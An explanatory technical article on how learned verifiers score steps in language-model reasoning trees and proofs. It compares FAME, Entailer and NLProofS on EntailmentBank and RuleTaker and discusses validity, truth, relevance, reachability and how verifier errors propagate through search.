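# Verifying Reasoning Trees: What Learned Checkers Catch and How Their Errors Reach the Answer

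## Reasoning trees and the questions a verifier can answer

A reasoning tree represents an argument. Its leaves are given facts, each inner node is a conclusion that should follow from the nodes directly beneath it, and the root is the claim to be proved. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can write arguments in this form. Developers often add a second model, a verifier, that scores a single inference or a whole unfinished tree. A search controller, which may be an ordinary program or another model, then uses the scores to choose which step to try next and which result to keep.

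The steps need checking because a correct final answer does not imply that the argument before it is correct, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. But "correct" covers several properties of an argument, and a verifier that measures one of them may give no information about the others.

### A small tree

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, describe a system called FAME that answers school science questions by building a tree for each answer option. Their opening example asks for a source of food for a mushroom, and the right option is "rotting organisms". FAME first turns the question and the option into one statement, the hypothesis, and then tries to derive it from a corpus of simple facts. Lightly reworded, the tree looks like this:

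```
Rotting organisms are a source of food for mushrooms  (hypothesis)
├── Rotting organisms give decomposers nutrients  (conclusion A)
│   ├── Dead organisms give decomposers nutrients  (fact 1)
│   └── Dead organisms rot  (fact 2)
└── Mushrooms are decomposers in the food chain  (conclusion B)
    ├── A mushroom is a kind of fungus  (fact 3)
    └── Fungi are decomposers in the food chain  (fact 4)
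```

A step is one inference, from one or more premises to one conclusion. Facts 1 and 2 are the premises for conclusion A, facts 3 and 4 are the premises for conclusion B, and A and B are the premises for the root. So the tree has seven nodes and three steps.

Premises entail a conclusion when their truth would make the conclusion true, but trees in ordinary language follow a looser standard. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, asked their annotators for conclusions that "a person would typically infer". The mushroom tree meets only this looser standard. Conclusion A depends on rotting organisms being dead, whereas fact 2 gives only the converse, and the last step replaces "nutrients" with "food". Few people would object to either step, but strict entailment would require two more premises. A verifier that learns from such trees will also learn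 the looser standard.

### Four questions about a step

A verifier can answer four questions about a step: are its premises true (truth), does its conclusion follow from them (validity), does the conclusion help to prove the hypothesis (relevance), and can the correct answer still be reached from there (reachability)? Lee and Hockenmaier's survey divides them in nearly the same way, into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Utility covers both progress along a known solution and the expected result of continuing from the step. Coherence means that whatever a step relies on has already appeared, which a tree mostly ensures by making every step name its premises.

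Whether an inference is valid doesn't depend on whether its premises are true. Suppose we replace facts 3 and 4 with "a mushroom is a kind of plant" and "plants make their own food from sunlight". It follows that a mushroom makes its own food from sunlight. The inference is valid, but the first premise is false. Hong and colleagues found an invalid step with true premises in FAME's own output. The premises were that planting trees has a positive impact on an environment and that a negative impact is the opposite of a positive one. The system concluded that planting a tree has a negative impact.

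Another of FAME's failures shows validity without relevance. The hypothesis was that granite can be used to study the history of organisms, and the tree's conclusion was that granite can be used to study the history of rocks, which may well follow from the facts but doesn't support the hypothesis. The opposite failure, a relevant step that doesn't follow from the premises, is harder to notice. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example in which the hypothesis is that the next new moon will be on June 30. The premises state only that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. An earlier model wrote that the next new moon would come 28 days after June 2, which leads to the hypothesis, but the premises don't mention June. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model given the hypothesis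 tends to invent steps toward it, while a model without the hypothesis produces many valid steps that don't help prove it.

A step that copies one of its premises is strictly valid, since any statement entails itself, but it adds nothing. Hong and colleagues told their human judges to count such steps as invalid. This affects the figures because copying is common. When Dalvi and colleagues sorted the faulty steps in a sample from their model's imperfect trees, 41 percent merely repeated an input sentence, and 47 percent drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

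Reachability is easiest to see in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A verifier that only checks arithmetic would still pass this step. When GPT-4 wrote its solutions straight through, around 60 percent of attempts had already failed after the first step, through either an invalid move or a legal one like this.

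Relevance and reachability differ when facts are missing. Conclusion B belongs to the proof about mushrooms, but if fact 1 is not among the sentences available to the system, deriving B will not get it to the root. Dalvi and colleagues' baseline has this problem when it retrieves its own facts from a large corpus, because it finds only 66.1 percent of the facts it needs on average. Conversely, an irrelevant step in this kind of tree usually does little harm to reachability, since the facts remain available and the search has only wasted some effort. In the Game of 24, every step uses up two numbers, so a wrong step can make 24 unreachable.

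### What each kind of verifier measures

A step verifier measures validity. It scores a step from its premises and conclusion alone, without using the hypothesis or the rest of the tree, so it should give the mushroom-as-plant step a high mark. Ensuring truth requires another safeguard. FAME takes its leaves only from a fixed corpus, which keeps out invented facts but leaves the system without any facts the corpus lacks. In mathematics, the usual checker is a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. Whether it measures validity or something closer to reachability depends on how its makers labelled the training steps.

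A state verifier scores an unfinished tree or solution as a whole. FAME's version averages the validity of the steps so far with a measure of how well the highest conclusion supports the hypothesis, so it covers validity and relevance but not reachability. A tree without any steps scores zero, even though every proof is still possible at that point. FAME therefore has to rely on the search around the verifier to look ahead.

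Other state verifiers do assess reachability. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to rate the prospect of making 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) prints a similar prompt with a worked example in which 11 and 12 are left. Combining them gives 23, 1, 132 and 0.91, none of which is 24, so the example is labeled "impossible". Checking the options is easy with two numbers left, but with three or four the model is mostly estimating.

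An outcome value model learns the estimate from data. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, define the value of a partial solution as the probability that it ends in a correct answer. To train the model they sample many complete solutions to each question, label each solution 1 or 0 by its final answer, and attach that label to every partial solution along the way. The model then learns to predict the label with the smallest squared error. For any partial solution x, the prediction that minimises the error is the average of the labels it appears with:

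value(x) = (sampled solutions through x that end correctly) ÷ (all sampled solutions through x)

If ten sampled solutions begin with the same two steps and three of them end correctly, the ideal score after those two steps is 0.3, which can be calculated without anyone marking steps by hand.

This answers the reachability question, with two qualifications. The value depends on the model that wrote the solutions as much as on the position, so a position that a better solver would finish easily can still get a low score. And because the labels come from final answers alone, an invalid step gets a high value whenever correct answers tend to follow it. The June 2 step could get a high value this way. Yu and colleagues still think the forward view is right for steering a search, because the goal of a search is to reach a correct answer, and a record of correct steps doesn't guarantee that.

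### EntailmentBank and its measures

Much of the work on entailment trees relies on EntailmentBank, a dataset that Dalvi and colleagues built. It contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained graduate and undergraduate students built the trees, and a second person reviewed the individual steps. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took roughly 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

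The dataset has three tasks, and in each the system is given the hypothesis and must produce the tree. In Task 1, the system also receives only the leaf facts of the reference tree, so it just has to assemble them. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors, which are sentences that the reference tree doesn't use. Task 3 provides the full corpus, about 12,000 sentences by Yang and colleagues' count. The strongest of the original 2021 baselines, an 11-billion-parameter model, matched the reference tree completely in 35.3 percent of cases on Task 1, 25.6 percent on Task 2 and 2.9 percent on Task 3.

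A tree matches the reference completely only if it uses the right leaves, each step combines the same premises as the corresponding reference step, and each intermediate conclusion is close enough in meaning to the reference wording. A single deviation from any of these criteria makes the overall score zero. Each criterion also has a partial score, F1, which penalizes both missing and superfluous items.

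Suppose the mushroom tree is the reference and we score a rearranged version against it. The new tree derives conclusion B from facts 3 and 4, as before. It then combines B with fact 1 to get "dead organisms give mushrooms nutrients", and adds fact 2 to conclude that rotting organisms are a source of food for mushrooms. This argument uses the same four facts and seems just as good as the original, but only one of its three steps combines the same premises as a step in the reference. It gets a perfect leaf score, a step F1 of one third, and an overall mark of zero.

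Such cases are frequent enough to distort the results. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 Task 1 trees by hand and judged 58 percent of them fully correct, against 35.6 percent by the automatic measure. Yang and colleagues add that the problem is worse for long proofs, which can be rearranged in more ways, and that it affects leaf scores less. The baseline scored zero on Task 2 trees with six or more steps. Some of that is surely real failure, since it picked the right leaves for only 5.9 percent of those trees, but the measure may also have rejected some valid trees.

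### False acceptance, false rejection and search

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes an invalid step or a wrong solution, and a false rejection when it fails a valid step or a correct solution. If we treat comparison with a reference tree as a crude verifier, it produces many false rejections.

EntailmentBank's evaluation also uses a learned scorer, BLEURT, which rates how similar two sentences are, to decide whether an intermediate conclusion matches its reference. Dalvi and colleagues compared BLEURT with human ratings on 300 examples and found a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80. It therefore rejected 12% of the pairs that people accepted and accepted 20% of the pairs that people rejected.

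Suppose a step verifier had those same rates, and a generator proposed 100 steps, of which 90 were valid. The verifier would filter them well, passing about 79 valid steps and 2 invalid ones. If only 10 of the 100 were valid, it would pass about 9 valid steps and 18 invalid ones, so two thirds of the steps it accepted would be wrong. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, so they are of little use without a rough idea of what share of the generator's steps are valid.

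They also mean different things in different searches. Greedy search takes the best-looking next step each time and never goes back. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions, extends each one, and cuts the pool back to that number after every round. Monte Carlo tree search runs many trial paths, credits the steps on each path with how well it turned out, and steers later trials toward steps that have done well or that it has hardly tried. Best-of-N samples N complete solutions and returns the one the verifier scores highest. Since best-of-N only compares finished solutions, its verifier doesn't need to judge whether a partial solution can still reach the answer. Greedy search and beam search discard partial solutions, so a false rejection in either can remove the only route to the answer.

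### Written steps and the model's own computation

Every verifier described so far judges text, and a valid written step does not show that the model reached its answer that way. For example, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers as a kind of helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these helices. A model like that could write out a flawless column sum that does not describe how it computed the total.

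Whether written reasoning reflects the underlying computation, a property usually called faithfulness, is an open question. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut a model's written reasoning short, plant mistakes in it or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same after the argument is broken, the argument probably wasn't producing the answer. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Hong and colleagues also call their trees faithful, but they mean that the root supports the chosen option, which is a relation between two pieces of text. FAME has an advantage here because the program chooses its answer largely by the trees' scores, so the answer depends on the written argument by design. But what happens inside the network that writes each conclusion is as hidden as in any other language model.

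## Entailer: separate scores for the premises and the inference

FAME relies on a corpus for the truth of its leaf facts. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes an earlier system that does not use a corpus. Its language model writes the premises, so the system has to judge whether they are true as well as whether the inference is valid, and it scores the two separately.

FAME also works forward, combining facts until it reaches the hypothesis, whereas Entailer works backward from the hypothesis, looking for premises that would support it and then for premises that would support those.

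### Three tasks for one model

A single network does all of this, an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5. A marker in the input selects one of three tasks:

- Given a hypothesis, write premises that may entail it.
- Given a statement, score from 0 to 1 whether it is true. This is the direct score.
- Given premises and a conclusion, score from 0 to 1 whether the premises entail the conclusion. This is the entailment score.

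Both scores come from the probabilities the network assigns to "true" and "false" as outputs. For the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the network generates the premises "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". It gives the first premise a direct score of 0.995 and the inference an entailment score of 0.998. The entailment score serves as a step verifier.

### One backward step

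To find support for a hypothesis, Entailer samples several sets of premises. It picks each word partly at random from the more probable ones, so repeated attempts usually produce different arguments. In the best configuration, it samples six sets for the hypothesis at the root and one for each statement lower down. It then scores every premise and every inference, discards any set in which one of these scores is below 0.5, and multiplies the scores of each remaining set:

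proof score = (direct scores of all premises, multiplied together) × entailment score

With two premises at 0.9 and an inference at 0.8, the proof score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Another set with two premises at 0.99 and an inference at 0.6 scores only 0.588, so Entailer selects the first. If the scores were accurate probabilities and their errors independent, the product would be the chance that the whole step is sound. The errors are probably not independent, because one network produces all the scores.

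Entailer keeps the best set and treats each premise in it as a new hypothesis. Suppose it can derive the first premise from two others that score 0.98 each, with an inference score of 0.99. That proof scores about 0.95, which is higher than the premise's direct score of 0.9, so the premise's score rises to about 0.95 and the root proof's score to about 0.685. If the new proof had scored only 0.85, Entailer would have discarded it and left the premise as a leaf. A premise that already scores 0.99 can barely improve, so the tree grows mainly beneath the weaker premises.

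Support for the premises can't make up for a weak inference. In the example, the root proof can never score above 0.8, however well supported the premises are. The algorithm uses this ceiling to save time. Below the root, it tries to prove a statement's premises only if the entailment score is higher than its confidence in the direct judgement. The search is still slow, taking about 80 seconds per four-option question for one-level proofs and about 360 seconds for proofs of up to three levels.

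### The direct answer or the proof

A statement can therefore have two scores, one from asking the network directly and one from the best proof. Tafjord and colleagues describe the overall score as the higher of the two. Their full algorithm is more careful, since a low direct score can also express confidence that the statement is false. It calculates

direct confidence = the larger of (direct score) and (1 − direct score)

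and prefers the proof only if the proof score is higher than this. Our proof at 0.648 would replace a direct score of 0.6 but not one of 0.7. It wouldn't replace a direct score of 0.25 either, because the network is then 0.75 confident that the statement is false. Simply taking the higher score would have let the proof win.

Entailer makes an exception for the root, where it always keeps a proof so that every answer comes with an argument. It repeats the search for every answer option and returns the option with the highest-scoring proof.

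Tafjord and colleagues also tried a combined version that takes the highest-confidence answer from either method. Its answer differed from the one with the best proof on 16.8 percent of questions in one test set and 14.2 percent in the other, so the proof no longer always determined the answer.

Proofs help most when they replace an uncertain claim with more certain ones. The network scored "a suit of armor conducts electricity" as uncertain, but it gave high scores to "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". It already gave a high score to the claim that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system, so splitting that claim into two claims about mass had no obvious benefit.

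### The human-labelled steps

The training trees in EntailmentBank contain 4,175 valid steps and no invalid ones. To get invalid steps, Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of Entailer to generate one-step arguments for wrong answers. The 1,313 training questions have three wrong options each, so this gave 3,939 arguments. After dropping those with more than two premises, they asked three crowdworkers to label each premise and each inference. If there was no majority, they asked three more. They ended up with labels for 7,013 premises and 3,391 inferences. Hong and colleagues, who later reused the inferences to train FAME's verifier, count 1,827 as valid and 1,564 as invalid.

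Workers judged 54 percent of the inferences valid, even though all of them led to wrong answers. One argument of this kind is that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The workers were instructed to imagine that someone had convinced them of the premises and then ask whether they would believe the conclusion. Examples like the rabbit argument teach the network that an inference can be valid even when a premise is false.

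*BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) introduces a test set built partly from steps that Entailer wrote for wrong answers, and its examples show the main ways that invalid steps fail. One step concludes that armor conducts water from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity". Both premises are true, but the conclusion is about a different property. Another step has both a false premise and a bad inference. It concludes that armor conducts electricity from "armor is made of wood" and "wood conducts heat".

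Entailer's training data contains few invalid steps with true conclusions. The steps from EntailmentBank lead to true conclusions and all count as valid, while the invalid steps all argue for wrong answers. A network could therefore score well partly by treating steps with true conclusions as valid. BaRDa includes invalid steps with true conclusions, such as the inference that galaxies have stars because galaxies and stars are both celestial bodies. When Clark and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it recognised 90.0 percent of invalid steps that contained a false statement, but only 42.1 percent of those in which every statement was true. They didn't run this comparison on Entailer, but its training data would have done little to correct such a bias.

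The labels are also noisy. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, calculated that Entailer's annotators agreed 70 percent of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Weir and colleagues blame the instructions, which asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. They also found many redundant, irrelevant or fallacious arguments in this dataset and a similar one.

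### The entailment score on other data

The entailment score performs well on material like its training data. In *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the 11-billion-parameter model on 100 examples from Entailer's dataset and measured an average F1 over the two labels of 0.91, the same as for people. Across ten datasets, the model averaged 0.67 and people averaged 0.73. Several of those datasets require a judge to fill in unstated knowledge from a long passage, which is a different task from checking a short step.

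The test by Weir and colleagues is closer to how a search would use the score. They took about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT proposed during a proof search and rated each from 1 to 5 under a detailed rubric, counting 4 or 5 as valid. Only 27 percent of the steps passed. On science questions, 45 percent of the steps that Entailer accepted were valid, and it accepted 68 percent of the valid ones. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the figures were 33 and 90 percent. Accepting every step would have been right about 27 percent of the time over the whole set, so Entailer's score filtered out very little on the Wikipedia questions.

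The science result is partly unfair to Entailer, because the rubric for those questions also penalizes false premises, which shouldn't affect the entailment score. But the score did worse on the Wikipedia questions, where the annotators didn't rate truth.

### Answer accuracy and human judgements

Tafjord and colleagues tested the whole system on 500 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and 557 from QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another. They did not train the system on either dataset.

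| Method | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score alone | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Best proof, six samples at the root, up to three levels | 75.2% | 75.4% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Sampling six arguments instead of one helped slightly, and allowing deeper proofs made no significant difference. Choosing answers by their proofs therefore neither lowered accuracy nor clearly improved it, so the case for the method depends on the quality of the arguments.

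To assess that quality, six annotators compared 100 of Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering model, without knowing that the explanations came from different systems. They said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs and 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's in 57 percent of cases and Macaw's in 23 percent. They judged about 90 percent of Entailer's premises correct, marked one false, and were unsure about the rest.

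All 100 proofs were for correct answers, though, and a correct answer can usually be supported with true premises. The test therefore provides little evidence about the proofs Entailer generates for wrong answers.

### False premises in valid arguments

A strictly valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise. Entailer can therefore prove a wrong option only if a false premise gets a high direct score or an invalid step gets a high entailment score. The direct score is a weak safeguard because it comes from the same network that wrote the premise. A network that learned a mistaken association in training is likely both to write the false statement and to score it as true.

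For an OpenBookQA question about desert plants, Entailer concluded that the plants grow closer together. Its premises were that a desert contains little water and that, as water decreases, plants are forced closer together to conserve it. The conclusion follows from these premises, but the second one is false.

Generating more candidates can make this worse. With six samples per option, a four-option question produces six candidate proofs of the right answer and eighteen of wrong ones. If each of the eighteen had a 5 percent chance of passing both scores, and the chances were independent, at least one would pass about 60 percent of the time. It would still have to outscore the best proof of the right answer, but Entailer selects the proof with the highest product of scores, which favors premises that the network overrates.

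Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct score alone picked the right answer. They traced 33 percent of these failures to a false premise and 20 percent to faulty questions. The remaining 47 percent were reasoning errors that the entailment score had let through:

- In 20 percent of the failures, a premise nearly repeated the hypothesis.
- In 10 percent, the inference was plainly invalid. One proof concluded that new leaves begin to grow during fall, because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow.
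- In 9 percent, the argument ran backward from a possible explanation. Cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat, so Entailer concluded that cooking requires a fire.
- In 8 percent, a general rule had an exception. Seeds are often inside fruits, and a strawberry is a fruit, but its seeds are on the outside.

False premises are probably more common among Entailer's wrong answers than the 33 percent found in the sample. The sample leaves out every question that both methods got wrong, where one mistaken belief could have caused both errors. If the 51 cases come from the configuration with 75.2 percent accuracy, there were about 73 such questions.

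Splitting the scores at least lets a reader locate the fault. Tafjord and colleagues sketch a conversation in which the system generates the argument that a magnet attracts a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper isn't magnetic, and the system runs again with that correction as part of its input, which works because the correction comes from outside the network.

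Hong and colleagues later checked Entailer's trees by hand on 50 questions from EntailmentBank. They judged 72.8 percent of the facts true and 48.0 percent of the steps valid. Only 24.0 percent of the trees had all true facts, all valid steps, and a conclusion that supported the chosen answer. FAME had no false facts in the same comparison.

These figures are much lower than those from the earlier human evaluation, for several reasons. Hong and colleagues used a 770-million-parameter version of Entailer, about one fourteenth the size of the original, and counted a step that merely repeated a premise as invalid. They also judged the tree for whichever option the system had chosen, right or wrong. The smaller model answered only 53.1 percent of the full test set correctly, so nearly half of the trees in a typical sample would argue for wrong answers, and a valid proof of a wrong answer needs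 a false premise.

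## NLProofS: a step verifier inside a search for proofs

NLProofS, which Yang and colleagues published in the same year as Entailer, takes the leaves of its proofs from a given list of facts, whereas Entailer generates its own premises and scores them with the same network. NLProofS treats the given facts as true, so only the inferences need checking. It scores them with a separate network, and a search program uses the scores to look for the proof with the strongest steps. Like FAME, NLProofS works forward from the facts.

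### Relevance from the generator, validity from the verifier

NLProofS is designed to address the trade-off between validity and relevance. In the new-moon example, EntailmentWriter, the EntailmentBank baseline, had the hypothesis in its input and generated the date June 2 to reach it, although the premises don't mention June. NLProofS instead generated the conclusion that the next new moon would come 28 days after the last one. This follows from the same premises, but the proof still needs a fact that gives the date of the last new moon.

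Some earlier systems prevented such inventions by hiding the hypothesis from the model that writes the conclusions. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, took this route, and their system's steps were valid 17 percentage points more often than those of an end-to-end T5 model. But hiding the hypothesis leads to irrelevant steps. Yang and colleagues illustrate both problems with a proof about solar heating:

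```
Solar is a kind of renewable energy for heating homes  (hypothesis)
├── Energy is used for heating homes  (conclusion A)
│   ├── Homes are buildings  (fact 1)
│   └── Energy is used for heating buildings  (fact 2)
└── Solar is a kind of renewable energy  (conclusion B)
    ├── Solar is renewable  (fact 3)
    └── Solar is a kind of energy  (fact 4)
```

A model that isn't given the hypothesis might combine facts 1 and 2 into "homes are buildings that can be heated using energy", which is valid but doesn't help prove the hypothesis. If it is given the hypothesis, it might instead write "solar is used for heating homes", although neither fact mentions solar. NLProofS gives the generator the hypothesis so that its steps are relevant, and uses the verifier to catch steps that the facts don't support.

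The generator is a version of T5 with 737 million parameters. Given the hypothesis, the facts and the proof so far, it writes the next step. To train it, Yang and colleagues cut the reference trees into partial proofs. When the generator is learning the step that concludes B, the partial proof must leave out B and the root, but it includes or omits conclusion A at random because A is on another branch. Every step in this training data is valid.

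### Negative examples without annotators

The verifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that developers often train to classify text. It takes the premises of one step, in random order, and the step's conclusion, and outputs a validity score from 0 to 1. It does not receive the hypothesis, so an invented step can't score higher for leading toward it.

The reference proofs supply the valid training steps. For invalid ones, Yang and colleagues alter the valid steps automatically, whereas Entailer's developers paid crowdworkers for labels. The program makes four kinds of change:

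- It removes one or more premises. "Solar is a kind of energy" alone doesn't show that solar is a kind of renewable energy.
- It replaces a premise with a similar sentence from the list of facts, which it finds by keyword search. "Solar is renewable" and "wind is a kind of energy" don't support conclusion B either.
- For EntailmentBank, it also copies a premise as the conclusion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a step is technically valid, but they want the verifier to reject it because it is useless.
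- For RuleTaker, a dataset of artificial logic puzzles, it also negates the conclusion.

The first two changes leave the conclusion unchanged, so the same true statement appears in both valid and invalid steps. A network trained on these pairs has to compare the conclusion with the premises to tell valid steps from invalid ones. It can't just judge whether the conclusion is true, a shortcut that Entailer's data may have allowed.

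But the method produces only some of the errors that generators make. Dalvi and colleagues found a step where EntailmentWriter took the premises that a person is in a dark room and that a person is looking into the dark room, and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. The step combines its premises wrongly, and nothing in the conclusion suggests that a premise is missing or swapped. The EntailmentBank verifier gets no training examples of this kind of error.

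Some of the automatic labels are also questionable. Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to include all the knowledge a young child would need, so many premises state things an adult would take for granted. If the program removes "homes are buildings" from the solar proof, it labels the inference from "energy is used for heating buildings" to "energy is used for heating homes" as invalid, though most people would accept it. Training on such examples pushes the verifier toward a stricter standard than the one behind the reference trees and probably causes some false rejections. The program would also label a valid step as invalid if a replacement premise happened to support the conclusion.

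### The minimum rule

A score for each step doesn't yet give a score for a proof. NLProofS assigns 1.0 to every given fact and then works upward:

score of a conclusion = the smallest of (score of its step, scores of its premises)

The score of the root is the score of the proof. Suppose that in the solar tree the step to conclusion A scores 0.6, the step to conclusion B scores 0.7, and the final step scores 0.9. Then:

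- conclusion A scores min(0.6, 1.0, 1.0) = 0.6
- conclusion B scores min(0.7, 1.0, 1.0) = 0.7
- the hypothesis scores min(0.9, 0.6, 0.7) = 0.6

The proof's score is therefore the score of its lowest-scoring step. Raising the final step's score to 0.99 would not change it. If the search found a step to conclusion A that scored 0.8, the proof's score would rise to 0.7, because the step to B would then have the lowest score.

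Entailer multiplies its step scores, which would give 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 here. The product and the minimum differ most on long proofs. Ten steps that score 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35. The minimum makes long proofs look safer than they are because it ignores how small risks add up. It also ignores the number of weak steps, so a proof with scores of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.61 ranks above one with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, although the second has a much higher product. Multiplication, however, penalizes a proof for spelling out its reasoning in small steps, as EntailmentBank's trees do. Yang and colleagues present the minimum as one simple option and didn't compare it with others. FAME averages its step scores.

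Taking the minimum prevents the search from building circular arguments, because no conclusion can score higher than anything it depends on. Suppose conclusion C depends on conclusion A, and the generator then proposes to derive A from C. The new derivation of A can't score higher than C, which can't score higher than A already does. The search accepts a new derivation only if it raises the conclusion's score, so it rejects this one.

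### The search loop

NLProofS stores everything it has derived in one graph, in which each conclusion appears once, together with the best step found for it so far. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The generator writes a first proof one step at a time, and the program puts it in the graph.
2. The program picks part of the graph at random as a partial proof.
3. The generator proposes several next steps for that partial proof, and the program discards any that are malformed, such as a step with a premise the partial proof doesn't contain.
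4. The verifier scores each remaining step. The program averages this score with the probability that the generator assigned to the step.
5. The program calculates the score of each conclusion by the minimum rule. It adds new conclusions to the graph. If a conclusion is already there with a lower score, the program replaces its step and updates everything above it.
6. When a round changes nothing, the program stops and returns the proof beneath the hypothesis. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

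Suppose the graph contains the solar proof, which scores 0.6, and the generator proposes the invented conclusion that solar is used for heating homes. The generator scores this step 0.9 and the verifier scores it 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The conclusion enters the graph, but no proof that uses it can score above 0.5, so the old proof stays. If the verifier had wrongly scored the step 0.5, the average would have been 0.7, and a proof through the invented step could have replaced the valid one.

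NLProofS averages the verifier's score with the generator's, so the verifier can't rule out a step on its own. Even with a verifier score of zero, a step scores almost 0.5 if the generator is nearly certain of it, and that may be enough when the alternatives are weak. A false rejection does less harm than in beam search, because a valid step with a low score remains available until something better replaces it, although it limits the score of every proof built on it. The search may still stop too early, because it picks partial proofs at random and ends after a single unproductive one.

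### Complete proofs on EntailmentBank

On Task 2, where the facts include distractors, NLProofS matched the complete reference tree in 33.3 percent of cases. The best earlier result was 27.7 percent, from MetGen, whose developers had collected extra training data from Wikipedia and labelled 400 steps by type of reasoning. NLProofS also chose exactly the right facts more often than MetGen, in 58.8 percent of cases against 46.1. It matched slightly more complete trees than MetGen on Task 1 (38.9 percent against 36.5) but fewer on Task 3 (6.9 percent against 8.6).

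Only part of the improvement comes from the verifier. Yang and colleagues built a version of their generator that writes the whole proof in one pass, and it completed 27.1 percent of the Task 2 trees. Writing one step at a time, without a verifier or a search, raised this to 31.8 percent. Adding both raised it to 33.3 percent and doubled the time per question from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds. The search helped more on longer proofs, where a greedy generator has more chances to make a mistake.

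### RuleTaker

The verifier matters much more on RuleTaker. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced this dataset to test whether a language model could learn to reason from rules written in English. One of its puzzles includes the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and all rough people are green. It follows that Bob is green.

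A program writes each puzzle by randomly generating up to 16 facts and 9 rules in a logical notation, with names and attributes from short lists. It derives everything that follows from them, picks statements to ask about, and translates the whole puzzle into English with a few fixed sentence patterns. The program can therefore calculate the correct answer to every question. Clark and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model to answer true or false without producing a proof, and it was right about 99 percent of the time.

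In the original puzzles, anything that can't be proved counts as false. Yang and colleagues used a later version in which a statement can be provable, disprovable or neither, and kept only proofs of depth three or less. NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, which it forms by putting "I don't think" in front. A simple classifier then uses the two proof scores to pick one of the three answers. For example, if the statement scores high and its negation low, the statement should count as proved. NLProofS got 99.3 percent of the answers right, about the same as two earlier systems (99.2 and 99.8 percent).

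### Removing one score at a time

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of NLProofS to find out what each contributed. The EntailmentBank figures are for Task 2.

| Version | EntailmentBank: complete proofs | RuleTaker: correct answers | RuleTaker: correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with both scores | 33.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Search with the verifier score only | 29.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
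| Search with the generator score only | 31.9% | 67.0% | 91.4% |
| One step at a time, no search | 31.8% | 64.3% | 84.2% |
| Whole proof in one pass | 27.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |

On RuleTaker, removing the verifier score lowers answer accuracy by 32.3 points, while removing the generator score does not lower it. On EntailmentBank, removing the verifier score lowers performance by 1.4 points, and a search that relies on the verifier alone does worse than no search.

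Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Every hypothesis in EntailmentBank follows from the facts, and *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) criticizes the dataset for leaving out contradictions and undecided cases. A system can do well on it without ever rejecting a hypothesis. On RuleTaker, the answer depends on giving low scores to statements that don't follow. A generator trained only on valid steps isn't trained to do this, and it may assign a high probability to a proof of any statement.

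The results for the simplest RuleTaker questions, where the facts already include the statement or its opposite, fit this explanation. Without the verifier score, NLProofS answered 55.6 percent of these questions correctly, yet 98.9 percent of its proofs counted as correct. If the facts include "Bob is big" and the question is whether Bob is big, the generator probably cites that fact as proof of both the statement and its negation, with similar confidence. Either proof would pass, because the measure checks which facts a RuleTaker proof uses and how they fit together, but not the intermediate conclusions. The classifier would then have to choose between two similar scores, so its accuracy would be close to chance. The verifier's training includes steps with negated conclusions, the kind of error that causes this confusion.

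RuleTaker's few sentence patterns also make its steps easier to verify. A step either applies a rule correctly or it doesn't, and the automatically generated negative examples are almost always invalid steps. The verifier also has far more training data, with about 90,000 examples in this version of RuleTaker compared with 1,313 trees in EntailmentBank.

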